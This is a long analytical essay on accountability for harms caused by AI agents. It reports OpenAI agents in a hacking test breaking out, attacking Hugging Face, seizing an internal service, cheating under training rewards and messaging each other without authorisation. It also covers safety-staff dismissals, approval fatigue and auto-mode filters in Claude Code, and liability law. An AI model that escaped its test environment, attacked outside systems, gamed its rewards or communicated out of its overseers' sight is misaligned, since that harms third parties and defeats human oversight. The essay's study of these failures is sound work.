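According to employees in the same story, the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved. If that is right, the problem of many hands was less severe at the top than the number of teams suggests, because anyone looking for who was in charge of security could have started with these two.

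David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, has made a similar complaint under his own name. He helped draft the company's framework for managing risk and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model releases. In The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next without the careful controls he thought necessary, according to the Beijing newspaper 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026). Robinson wants AI companies to copy aviation and nuclear power, where several layers of protection keep one person's slip from causing a disaster. In November, staff at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic again accused managers of putting the AI race ahead of safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*.

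### The dismissals in October

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that had examined the agents' behaviour with another research group, Redwood Research. The Times did not say who wrote the earlier warnings, so there is no basis for assuming that any of the three did.

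The two sides disagree about the reasons for the firings. WNYC's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni called them "pretextual" and said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak said that the company put nothing in writing and blamed the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

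Wang's case concerned an executive's email, which the company had let her access for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access and nobody did. She also says that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for speaking up. It said that all three former employees had repeatedly broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that the company did not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it strongly agreed with the three's recommendations. OpenAI has not published details of the alleged violations, and the former employees say they have never received them, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

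The firings affect whether the next person reports a problem, though they came after the incident and cannot have caused it. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety overseers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that former colleagues have become afraid to speak. They argue that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone has to guess what is allowed. Speaking up had been common enough before the firings, since 394 OpenAI employees signed the July letter *Pacing the Frontier*.

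The dismissals could discourage colleagues from reporting problems even if OpenAI acted fairly. Colleagues who don't know the reason for a dismissal may suspect it was unfair, and in the volunteer's dilemma, when people stand to lose more by reporting, each is more likely to leave it to someone else. So far, though, the evidence that colleagues are afraid comes from the people who lost their jobs.

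### What the word "rogue" leaves out

The Times story opened with the claim that OpenAI's AI "went rogue". In a letter to Altman, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote about agents hijacking public websites to coordinate "rogue operations". OpenAI calls the models' actions "misaligned", meaning that they departed from the purpose of the assigned tasks.

Critics object that such words blame a disobedient machine for a management failure. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, refers to "so-called rogue agents", insists that they do what they are programmed to do, and calls for the company's management to be replaced. This is a long-standing complaint in computing, and Nissenbaum listed using the computer as a scapegoat among the barriers to accountability.

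Describing these events as "the agents went rogue" leaves out the decisions people made. Staff reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. They let a test continue after an alert, and they restarted testing two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. Executives had earlier chosen speed over the closer monitoring that two employees asked for.

Even so, people who use the word "rogue" can hold managers responsible. The Times used it at the top of a story about warnings that executives ignored, and Blumenthal used it in a letter demanding answers from a chief executive. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, after reading that the developer had been careless, participants blamed the developer more than the AI that robbed the bank. The experiments varied the facts but not the label, so they can't show how "rogue" affects readers. They do suggest that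 withholding facts about managers would protect the managers more than any choice of label.

Such facts are missing. Fortune (2026) reported that in the first days after the disclosure, AI executives were demanding to know of the model, "How did it rationalize its behavior?" OpenAI has since published extracts from the agents' recorded reasoning, including one that calls an attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized", but nothing comparable about its staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, points out that the technical report contains no employee's reasoning. The public therefore does not know what the on-call staff were thinking on 27 June, although it can read reasoning that an agent produced while deciding whether to go on.

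### Why the models' behaviour still needs study

Nobody wrote an instruction to attack Hugging Face, so Marcus's claim that the agents did what they were programmed to do is too simple. Modern models learn from rewards. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model in the incident, it found that complicated forms of cheating had become more frequent and that the training had reinforced them. Unauthorised communication between agents had also increased. Builders chose the rewards and are answerable for that choice, but they could discover its effects only by examining how the model behaved.

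That examination found that the hacking test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents that could not succeed and rarely gave up seem to have turned to outside systems. Removing impossible tasks, or giving agents an acceptable way to stop, might have prevented much of the trouble. Managers would not have learned this by looking only at the schedule and the chain of command.

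Blaming management alone also does not easily explain what happened at other companies. According to the Chinese summary of the Times story, Google, Meta and Anthropic have each disclosed that models left their test environments and attacked other systems without the company's knowledge. These companies may share OpenAI's haste, but they also share its training methods, and only a study of the models could separate the effects of haste from those of training. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of the company, blames both, and told the Times that OpenAI's security was poor and that sloppy training had made its models prone to such behaviour.

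People who know how models behave also cannot claim that nobody could have foreseen a harm. When MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh, an operator could plausibly say that a tame personality file had never led to anything like it, but an operator who has since read Shambaugh's posts and uses a similar file can no longer say so. OpenAI's staff lost this excuse within weeks, because by 27 June they had already watched agents in a test get round the limits on what they could do.

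### Where diffusion fits, and where it doesn't

The executives' answer to the two employees is the clearest case, one of schedule pressure and overruled dissent. The executives knew about the weakness and had the authority to fix it, but they went ahead and gave the release date as their reason. Unlike Darley and Latané's silent listeners, the two employees reported the problem they noticed without waiting for anyone else.

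The response of 5 July better fits the pattern of split information. The leaders in charge had authority and used it, but they did not know what a team had seen in May or what responders had seen eight days earlier. They did know that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service, so by Thompson's standard they should at least have asked what else the agents had been doing. Pressure to keep to the schedule might explain why testing resumed two days later. That would be consistent with the executives' emails, but no published document connects such pressure to the resumption of testing.

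Diffusion of responsibility most plausibly occurred in late May and on 27 June. OpenAI writes that such behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents, and it has since promised to settle who can decide to halt a test. If the safety, security and research teams share a problem, people in each can reasonably assume that another team is dealing with it. The on-call staff "advised" that stopping wasn't required, which may mean they thought the decision was somebody else's.

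The people involved may also not have seen the danger. Suppose the May team told nobody, which OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied. Suppose also that a team relying on others to act would stay silent 70% of the time, and a team that saw nothing alarming 90% of the time. Silence would then favour the explanation that the team saw no danger by 9 to 7, which is hardly any evidence either way. To establish diffusion of responsibility, an investigator would need a message or an interview showing that someone recognised the danger and held back because others could act.

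Moral distance has even less support. On 27 June OpenAI let the test run, and by 20 July it was blocking that test across the company. Five days later it stopped all training of the main model involved. Its staff had learned that there was a victim, and the outside world was about to learn it too, but the staff were no closer to the people at Hugging Face in any ordinary sense. Better information and the prospect of public blame are enough to explain the change, without assuming that anyone had come to care more.

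### What a single incident can prove

One well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen. If the operator's account of the set-up is true, the MJ Rathbun affair shows that an agent can attack a person without anyone having tricked it out of its safeguards. The Hugging Face incident shows that some of a company's staff can have the crucial facts while others make decisions without them. That conclusion is fairly safe because it comes from OpenAI's own admission, which reflects badly on the company.

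Neither case shows how often such incidents occur. Shambaugh noticed the attack at once, recognised its author as an AI and had the time and skill to investigate it. A less prepared victim might have left no record. Hugging Face caught its intruder and said so publicly. Incidents that victims don't notice or don't disclose are not counted.

It is also hard to tell from a single failure whether the decision behind it was reckless. If OpenAI's on-call staff had let 500 hacking tests continue after similar alerts and one had ended in a break-in, their judgement would have failed 0.2% of the time, compared with 20% if they had let only five continue. The account published on 27 June would be the same in either case, and OpenAI has not said how many such alerts its staff had received.

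METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the agents, called their own work "brief", and they had set out to examine the models. Nobody independent has published an equivalent study of the staff, covering what the on-call team believed it was allowed to stop, or whether the people who saw the messages in May thought someone else was already looking into them.

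## Tests of interface design and records of how people supervise agents

People usually supervise software through a screen, and the screen's designers choose what the supervisor sees, how long they have to react and how easily they can say no. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that these choices can create a "moral buffer", a layer of technology that lets people distance themselves from the effects of their decisions. Cummings wrote mainly about weapons and hospital software, where a decision can kill someone.

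### How a screen could act as a buffer

According to Cummings, a computer screen acts as a moral buffer because it keeps the people affected by a decision out of sight, and its users may come to treat the computer as the authority that made it. Cummings relates moral buffers to Bandura's moral disengagement but distinguishes the two, since a buffer is a device or procedure that makes it easier for a person to disengage.

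One example is APACHE, a program that hospital staff use to judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers advised using it only for consultation. But if its recommendations are usually right, overworked staff may start to follow them by default, and a doctor could then feel that the computer had decided to turn off the life support. Cummings also criticises a planning tool for military missions whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog.

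Cummings did not test whether APACHE or the dog changed anybody's sense of responsibility. Two of her other cases have simpler explanations, and people who cared a great deal about the victims could have made the same mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they thought was descending towards them. It was climbing, but the display didn't show how fast its altitude was changing, so the crew had to work that out during combat. In Iraq, operators of the Patriot missile system had ten seconds to veto the computer's choice of target.

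Cummings also overstates the effect of seeing the victim in Milgram's experiments. The refusal rate she gives for a learner in sight comes from the condition in which teachers had to hold his hand to the shock plate. Kirchkamp and Strobel came closest to testing the buffer. They found that deciders felt less responsible with a computer partner, but a human partner had about the same effect.

### How often people approve what an agent does

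Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for the user's approval by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

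Habits also change with experience, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

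The company also examined about a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built. People seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. These figures are upper limits because the model that classified the records sometimes labeled actions as involving a person when none was involved. Only 0.8% of all actions, such as emailing a customer, appeared irreversible. Sending a notice that ends a tenancy belongs in that small group, so figures drawn mostly from software work may be a poor guide to how people would supervise the rent agent.

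### Fatigue, trust or supervision by exception

A high approval rate is compatible with careful review, because someone who reads every request will still approve nearly all of them if nearly all are harmless. Users may also have good reason to trust the agent more over time. Among Anthropic staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

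Anthropic's preferred explanation is that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions fits this, but people who approve each action beforehand rarely need to interrupt. Interruptions would probably rise once they stopped approving, even if they watched no more closely. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users at the start.

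The reasons for interrupting matter more for moral distance. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). They were evidently watching whether the agent did their job well, which is weak evidence that they were watching for harm to anybody else.

Fatigue has more direct support. Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval but only 3% of requests to carry out single actions. They could say no when they had something substantial to judge, although they may have rejected some plans just because they preferred another approach. Anthropic also paid for a test with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, testers were asked to approve a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Of all the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17%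 of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen at least 50 requests.

The decline is consistent with fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the failure. Even early on, about 83% of testers let the command through. Some may not have understood it, and others may not have cared about a project that wasn't theirs. Asking testers afterwards what the command did would help distinguish these explanations.

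The company compared the testers with its "auto mode", a filter that uses an AI model to check risky actions in place of the user. The filter blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 that it let through, so those commands were apparently hard for people to catch too. Requiring both a tester and the filter to approve each command would have stopped 943, barely more than the filter alone.

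Anthropic tested its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe, but wants more independent confirmation of the company's claims about attacks hidden in material the agent reads. Anthropic's other comparison used sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users had chosen the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

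### Features that make people feel accountable

Click records show what supervisors did, but not whether they expected to be held accountable for it. In *Increasing Accountability Through User-Interface Design Artifacts*, published some years before coding agents, Vance, Lowry and Eggett (2015) tried to raise that expectation through screen design. They surveyed 318 employees of an American university who could open the academic records of about 1.5 million people. The university couldn't lock most of the records because staff needed broad access to do their jobs.

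Each employee read a story about someone who broke the rules by looking at records. The employee then saw four versions of the system's login screen and rated how likely they would be to do the same with each version and how accountable they would feel. The researchers switched four features on or off to make 16 possible screens, and they collected 1,272 ratings. The last column below multiplies each rise in felt accountability by 0.187, the study's estimate of how much one extra point of accountability reduced the intention to break the rules.

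| Feature on the screen | Rise in felt accountability (scale from 3 to 21) | Implied fall in intention (scale from 0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own photo, name and job title | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Signs that somebody audits users' activity | 1.12 | 0.21 |
| A log of what users do | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| Colleagues who are logged in | 0.32 | 0.06 |

Together the features raised felt accountability by 3.4 points, or 19% of the scale, which implies a fall in intention of about 0.6 points out of 10. Vance and colleagues call the effect of accountability on intention very large because they multiply the 0.187 by 32 points, the full range of changes that employees reported, but the features produced only about a tenth of that change. The implied figures also assume that the features affect intention only by making people feel accountable. The paper concludes that this is true of three features, but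 by its own stated rule, its confidence intervals support that conclusion only for the user's photo and details.

*Using Accountability to Reduce Access Policy Violations in Information Systems* (Vance, Lowry and Eggett, 2013), an earlier version of the 2015 study, described the mechanisms in words instead of pictures. It found that identifiability, awareness of logging, awareness of audit and the electronic presence of others all reduced people's intentions to break access rules. The researchers did not observe anyone opening a record in either study. In the 2015 study, labels also pointed out which features each screen had, so employees could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find, although the researchers' own checks found no sign that employees were trying to please them.

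People who snoop in a student's file do so deliberately, whereas an operator who approves a wrongful notice has usually just not looked closely. A photo and an audit log might motivate the operator to look, but they would not show that the tenant's payments carried an old reference number. The operator would also answer to the employer, and an employer that rewards speed could use the log to identify operators who read too slowly.

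### Making people give reasons

Another approach is to make people justify their decisions. Cummings describes an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) in which 39 of 40 people followed wrong advice from an automated aid, even though they could have checked it against other information. In a 2000 follow-up, people in a flight simulation had to justify their strategies and results. They followed bad advice less often, missed fewer problems that the aid had not pointed out, and performed better overall. Nobody in the simulator could be hurt, so the improvement probably came from closer attention rather than greater concern for a victim.

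Eargle, Vance and colleagues (2012) argue in *Justifying Breaking the Glass* that people who must give reasons before acting examine their motives, while those who must give them afterwards tend to defend what they did. "Breaking the glass" means overriding a block in an emergency, as when a doctor opens a blocked patient file. The researchers planned to fake a computer crash, leave participants waiting for 15 minutes without their phones, and count how many visited forbidden websites, which some could do only after typing a reason. A second experiment would test whether giving people a space to type their reasons made them more willing to override a block when they should.

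The 2012 paper presents the plan but no results, so its support for the idea comes only from earlier research. An operator who has to type a reason for every notice could paste "arrears" two hundred times. Asking for a reason only when a notice is unusual would make it harder to answer by habit.

### A cheap fix and its invented data

In 2012 Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that people filled in forms more honestly when they signed at the top instead of the bottom. The idea was that people who first sign a promise to tell the truth have honesty in mind when they fill in the rest. One of the paper's three studies covered 13,488 customers of an American car insurer. Those who signed at the top reported driving 10.3% more miles than those who signed at the bottom, presumably the more honest answer, since low mileage tends to keep premiums down.

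At least one insurer adopted the method, government agencies around the world tested it and other researchers cited the paper more than 400 times, according to BuzzFeed News. Then *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported six experiments that found no benefit. The research team included the five original authors. The team also noticed that the insurer's two groups had differed by about 15,000 miles before anyone signed the form, and published the old data.

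Anonymous researchers downloaded the file and, with the research blog Data Colada, found that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. About as many customers had supposedly driven 40,000 miles as 1,000, and none had driven more than 50,000. Customers had often rounded their earlier odometer readings, but the later readings showed no rounding. Half of the earlier readings for customers' first cars were in a different typeface from the rest, and these rows were near-copies of the other half, with a random number of up to 1,000 miles added. The data did not show who had fabricated them. The journal retracted the paper in 2021.

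Signatures and promises may still reduce dishonesty. In a small experiment, *Collective Honesty?* found that 2 of 20 people overstated their results after signing at the top of a form, compared with 9 of 23 who signed nothing. That compares signing with not signing, so it doesn't support the claim that where people sign matters. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, which reports seven larger studies, concluded that written honesty oaths might help, but only a little.

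A software maker could repeat the mistake by adding a box that reads "I have reviewed this notice", which costs almost nothing and would look good in a sales brochure. To find out whether the box works, the maker could plant notices it knows to be wrong, show the box to a randomly chosen half of the operators, and count how many wrong notices each group stops. If the maker published the full results, other people could check them, as they eventually did with the insurance data.

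### Proposals for the people who run agents

Showing operators whom a notice will affect is the most direct response to proximity distance. The approval screen might give the tenant's name, how long they have lived there and what will happen after the notice. Evidence from other settings is mixed. Footage of garment workers moved the engineer who watched it, but Maier and colleagues found no benefit from naming a victim. Nobody seems to have tested the idea with people who run agents. A good test would show some operators the tenant's personal details and others only the bank record. If the bank record alone helped operators stop more wrongful notices, that would mean they had lacked information rather than concern.

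If people had to give agents specific instructions, they could no longer use a vague goal as an excuse. The die-roll experiments support this requirement, but their participants were not running a working agent. For software teams, Cheong and colleagues suggest naming the kinds of choice an agent must refer to a person and having the agent list every choice its task left open. They say nobody has tested these suggestions with such teams. Supervision could also quickly become more work, since an agent that asks about everything would bring back the constant approval requests.

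Recording who approved each change should reduce diffusion of responsibility, because a named approver cannot assume that a colleague has checked it. Cheong and colleagues propose recording the approver along with the agent and settings that produced the change. They also propose keeping changes small enough for one person to read, and adding a second reviewer for sensitive choices. By contrast, Cummings recommends involving as few people as possible in a decision, because people tend to make less effort in groups. Giving each reviewer a different thing to check might satisfy both recommendations. The university survey suggests that identifying people has a small effect on their intentions, but if an approver had no time to consider a change, recording their name would mainly create a moral crumple zone.

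Some operators are absent, like the one who left MJ Rathbun running for days after it attacked Shambaugh. Designers could make an agent stop unless its operator had looked at its recent work, for instance by opening three completed runs each morning. This would limit the harm even if the operator didn't care. Claude Code already has a related rule for auto mode. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it hands control back to the user, or shuts down if no user is there. But the rule responds to repeated blocking rather than to the user's absence, so an unattended agent would keep running if its harmful actions got past the filter. Stopping can also do harm if the agent handles urgent repairs as well as rent. It is untested whether a daily check would keep operators attentive or become something they click through without reading.

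Tenants could also help to supervise the agent if every notice told them how to reach its operator. They would mainly supply missing information, because they know about payments that the ledger lacks. Contact may also reduce the distance between operator and tenant, and an operator who expects a phone call has a selfish reason to read more carefully. Robodebt's designers instead left the compliance team's phone number off the letters. The benefit is also untested for agents and would depend on whether the operator could suspend a notice while checking the complaint.

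### Two hundred requests a day

Suppose the rent agent sends its operator 200 approval requests a day, exactly one of which is harmful, and the operator has 50 minutes to review them. The company can show the operator all 200 in the same format, or use a filter that shows only the ten riskiest and approves the rest automatically. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

| | All 200 shown alike | Only the ten riskiest shown |
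|---|---|---|
| Time for each request | 15 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Chance that the operator sees the harmful one | 100% | 80% |
| Chance of stopping it once seen | 10% | 75% |
| Overall chance of stopping it | 10% | 60% |
| Harmful requests that go through in 250 working days | 225 | 100 |

When the screen shows all 200 requests, an operator who approves everything is right 99.5% of the time and learns from experience that reading them is a waste of effort. When it shows only the ten riskiest, about one request in 12 is harmful, so the operator has more reason to read each one, and has twenty times as long to do it.

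The operator sees and approves 50 of the 100 harmful requests that still go through, and the filter never shows them the other 50. A 20% miss rate is close to the 17% that Anthropic measured when it tried its filter on 52 real cases in which its agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the company examined, the filter had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

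A poor filter would be worse than none. If it picked ten requests at random, they would include the harmful one only 5% of the time, and the operator would stop fewer than 4% of harmful requests. Filtering works better than showing the operator everything only if the filter includes the harmful request more than about 13% of the time. A person who spent five minutes on every request would stop 75% of the harmful ones, more than with filtering, but would need nearly 17 hours a day. Anthropic similarly says its own filter is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

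The company could also check two of the 190 hidden requests each day, chosen at random. At five minutes each, this would take another ten minutes a day and find a harmful request about once every two and a half years. A single letting company would therefore learn almost nothing about its filter. If 2,000 companies did this and the software maker pooled the results, the checks would find nearly 800 harmful requests a year, enough to show what the filter was missing.

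The choice of screen also changes who is recorded as having approved harmful requests. When the operator sees every request, the log records their approval of 225 harmful ones a year, although they had 15 seconds for each. With the filter, it records their approval of 50. The other 50 went through without individual approval because somebody decided that the operator would see only ten requests a day.

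## Liability law and accountability inside organisations

An operator whose name is logged beside every approval knows that somebody may ask about it later. Whether that makes the operator more careful depends on who will ask, what they will ask about and how early the operator learns that they will have to answer. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research and found that accountability sometimes reduced errors of judgement, sometimes made no difference and sometimes made them worse.

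### When having to explain oneself helps

Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think most carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to an audience with five features:

- People do not know which answer the audience prefers.
- The audience wants accuracy.
- It cares more about how people decide than about a particular result.
- It is reasonably well informed.
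- It has a legitimate reason to ask.

People tend to tell an audience what they know it wants to hear, and to defend decisions they have already committed to. A letting company may get better settings for its rent agent if it announces a review before anyone chooses them, whereas a review announced after a wrongful eviction is more likely to produce excuses.

People can be held accountable for outcomes, such as the number of wrongful notices, or for process, meaning how they made their decisions, such as whether they tested the payment matcher on old reference numbers. In experiments on failing investments, outcome accountability made people more likely to keep putting money in, apparently to prove their first choice right, while process accountability made them less likely to do so.

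When harm is rare, outcomes are an especially poor guide to how careful an operator is. In the example of 2,000 letting companies, about 5% would have at least one wrongful notice, or about 2.5% if careful supervision halved the rate of such notices. A head office that judged operators by results would see clean records from about 95% of careless operators and 97.5% of careful ones, and could hardly tell them apart.

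Accountability for process can also fail when an operator follows a procedure without thinking about its purpose. In some of the experiments, accountable people gave more weight to irrelevant details, perhaps to show that they had considered everything.

Professionals may also respond differently from laboratory volunteers. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which advertising agency staff discussed an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to rather than what was most accurate. A builder who answers mainly to a sales director might do the same with test results. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) calls accountability "no panacea" and recommends testing any new accountability system in controlled field trials.

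### California's two laws

Courts usually consider negligence after someone has suffered harm, but they examine the process that led to it. California's general rule, as the state's Senate Judiciary Committee summarises it, is that people are responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, enacted as AB 316, has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

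The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban narrow but targeted. It stops the model company, the software maker and the letting company from blaming the agent, but it creates no new duty of care. Defendants may still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or blame one another. If the rent agent wrote to tenants' employers, the software maker could no longer say "the agent decided to", but it could still argue that nobody could have expected this. The philosophers' responsibility gap therefore remains available as an argument about foreseeability, which should get weaker as builders learn what agents do.

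SB 53, in force since the same day, protects some people who report dangers. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They may not retaliate against employees who handle the risk of serious safety incidents for reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague who can act on the report. The employee must reasonably believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that it poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Covered companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also let these employees report anonymously and update them monthly.

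In the volunteer's dilemma, these rules reduce what a person loses by reporting, but only for a few people. SB 53 would not protect an engineer who found the payment-matching fault at the software maker, because the company does not train the kind of model the law covers and a hundred evictions fall far below its threshold for harm. The engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected law-breaking. SB 53's list of who can receive protected reports also leaves out independent evaluators such as METR, the organisation at the centre of the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in October.

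### European rules on products and deployers

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

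Several of the directive's rules address the problem of many hands. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so a model company could be liable alongside the software maker. Each is liable to the victim for the whole damage, even if a third party such as a careless operator contributed to it. Neither can exclude this liability in its terms of service. The directive's introductory notes add that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that follows. These rules create a situation much closer to what Kiener calls an abundance of responsibility than to a responsibility gap.

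The tenant would probably still get nothing under the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so a tenant who had to pay for a move could claim only if the eviction had also caused, say, a recognised illness. The directive also exempts free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

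The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped more. It would have covered fault-based claims under national law, where a tenant's financial loss may count. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claimants whose losses fall outside product liability must therefore usually prove fault and causation under each country's ordinary rules.

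The EU's AI Act regulates what companies do before any harm occurs. Deployers of systems the Act classes as high-risk must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend it if it presents a serious risk. They must also assign people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" to supervise it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

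The list includes reclaiming public benefits, so a European Robodebt would fall under these duties, but it does not include sending eviction notices. A tenant in the EU would do better to invoke data protection law, which already gives people a right to human review of many fully automated decisions that seriously affect them.

### "The machine did it" in court

Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel. Before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued that it was not liable for information the chatbot gave. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible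 for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

A German court went further in a judgment dated 28 May 2026, holding Google liable for AI summaries that had linked two publishing companies to subscription scams (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, 12 June). PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's reasons for treating the summaries as Google's own statements. The summaries used their own words and structure and made claims that appeared in none of the linked sources. The publishers might also have nobody to sue if Google were liable only for obvious violations, as an ordinary search engine is, because the cited websites never made the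 claims.

Google argued that informed users know they should not blindly trust AI. The judges replied that a summary would lose much of its usefulness if people had to check it link by link. They also held that Google could have compared the summary with its sources. The publishers' lawyer had complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google answered that it could not process the email and referred the lawyer to an online form. Eight days later, a search still produced a similar summary. Nobody had to prove that a Google employee was indifferent to the publishers, since the company had the complaint and the means to check it.

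When the court considered Google's freedom of expression, it gave less weight to the opinions in the summary because an algorithm had produced them and they did not express any person's convictions. The injunction carried fines of up to €250,000 per violation.

Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) is, for now, too confident in concluding that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is responsible for what the system says. It cites decisions in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that lead in the same direction. However, the Munich ruling is preliminary, and Google said it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). The Frankfurt court accepted such liability in principle but dismissed the claim because the summary was not false. The Hamm case may go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and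 the tribunal in *Moffatt* cannot bind other courts.

### Why liability may stop at the deployer

Air Canada and Google both dealt with the public directly, and Google had also built its system. Neither case settles when a model company is liable for what someone else's software does with its model. This question matters because liability does little to prevent harm when it falls on a company that cannot fix the fault.

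Suppose each wrongful notice costs a tenant $3,000 and one affected tenant in 20 sues the letting company and wins. A letting company that expects 0.05 wrongful notices can expect to pay 0.05 × 1/20 × $3,000 = $7.50 in damages. It will hardly change its behaviour for that amount, and it cannot rewrite the payment matcher anyway. Across all 2,000 companies, the expected damages total $15,000, which might well cover the week an engineer would need to add the missing check. But the software maker has that financial reason to add it only if tenants can sue it too or its contracts require it to reimburse the letting companies.

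Claims against the model company are harder still. The company can argue that it could not foresee what strangers would build, that the software maker's instructions caused the harm, or that its contracts forbid such uses. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) distinguishes three situations involving harm that the user did not fully choose and the developer did not specifically foresee. When someone uses an agent purely as a tool, Yao would apply the ordinary law on defective products and inadequate warnings. When a user and an agent plan together, Yao draws on the law about people who act in concert. The third situation, autonomous drift, includes something like the unprompted letters to employers.

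A victim may not know whom to sue. *How to Count AIs* points out that a "single" agent is often several instances running on different models, and that agents can copy, split and merge. The operator of MJ Rathbun switched between several companies' models, so Shambaugh could not have told from the post which company's model had written it.

*A Legal Framework for AI Agents* doubts that anyone can design rules for all this in advance and recommends adapting agency law, which governs people who act on others' behalf, as cases arise. This avoids writing rules for problems that never occur. But courts can only rule on cases that somebody brings, and a tenant who has lost $3,000 may not be able to afford to sue.

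### Dogs, foxes and wolves

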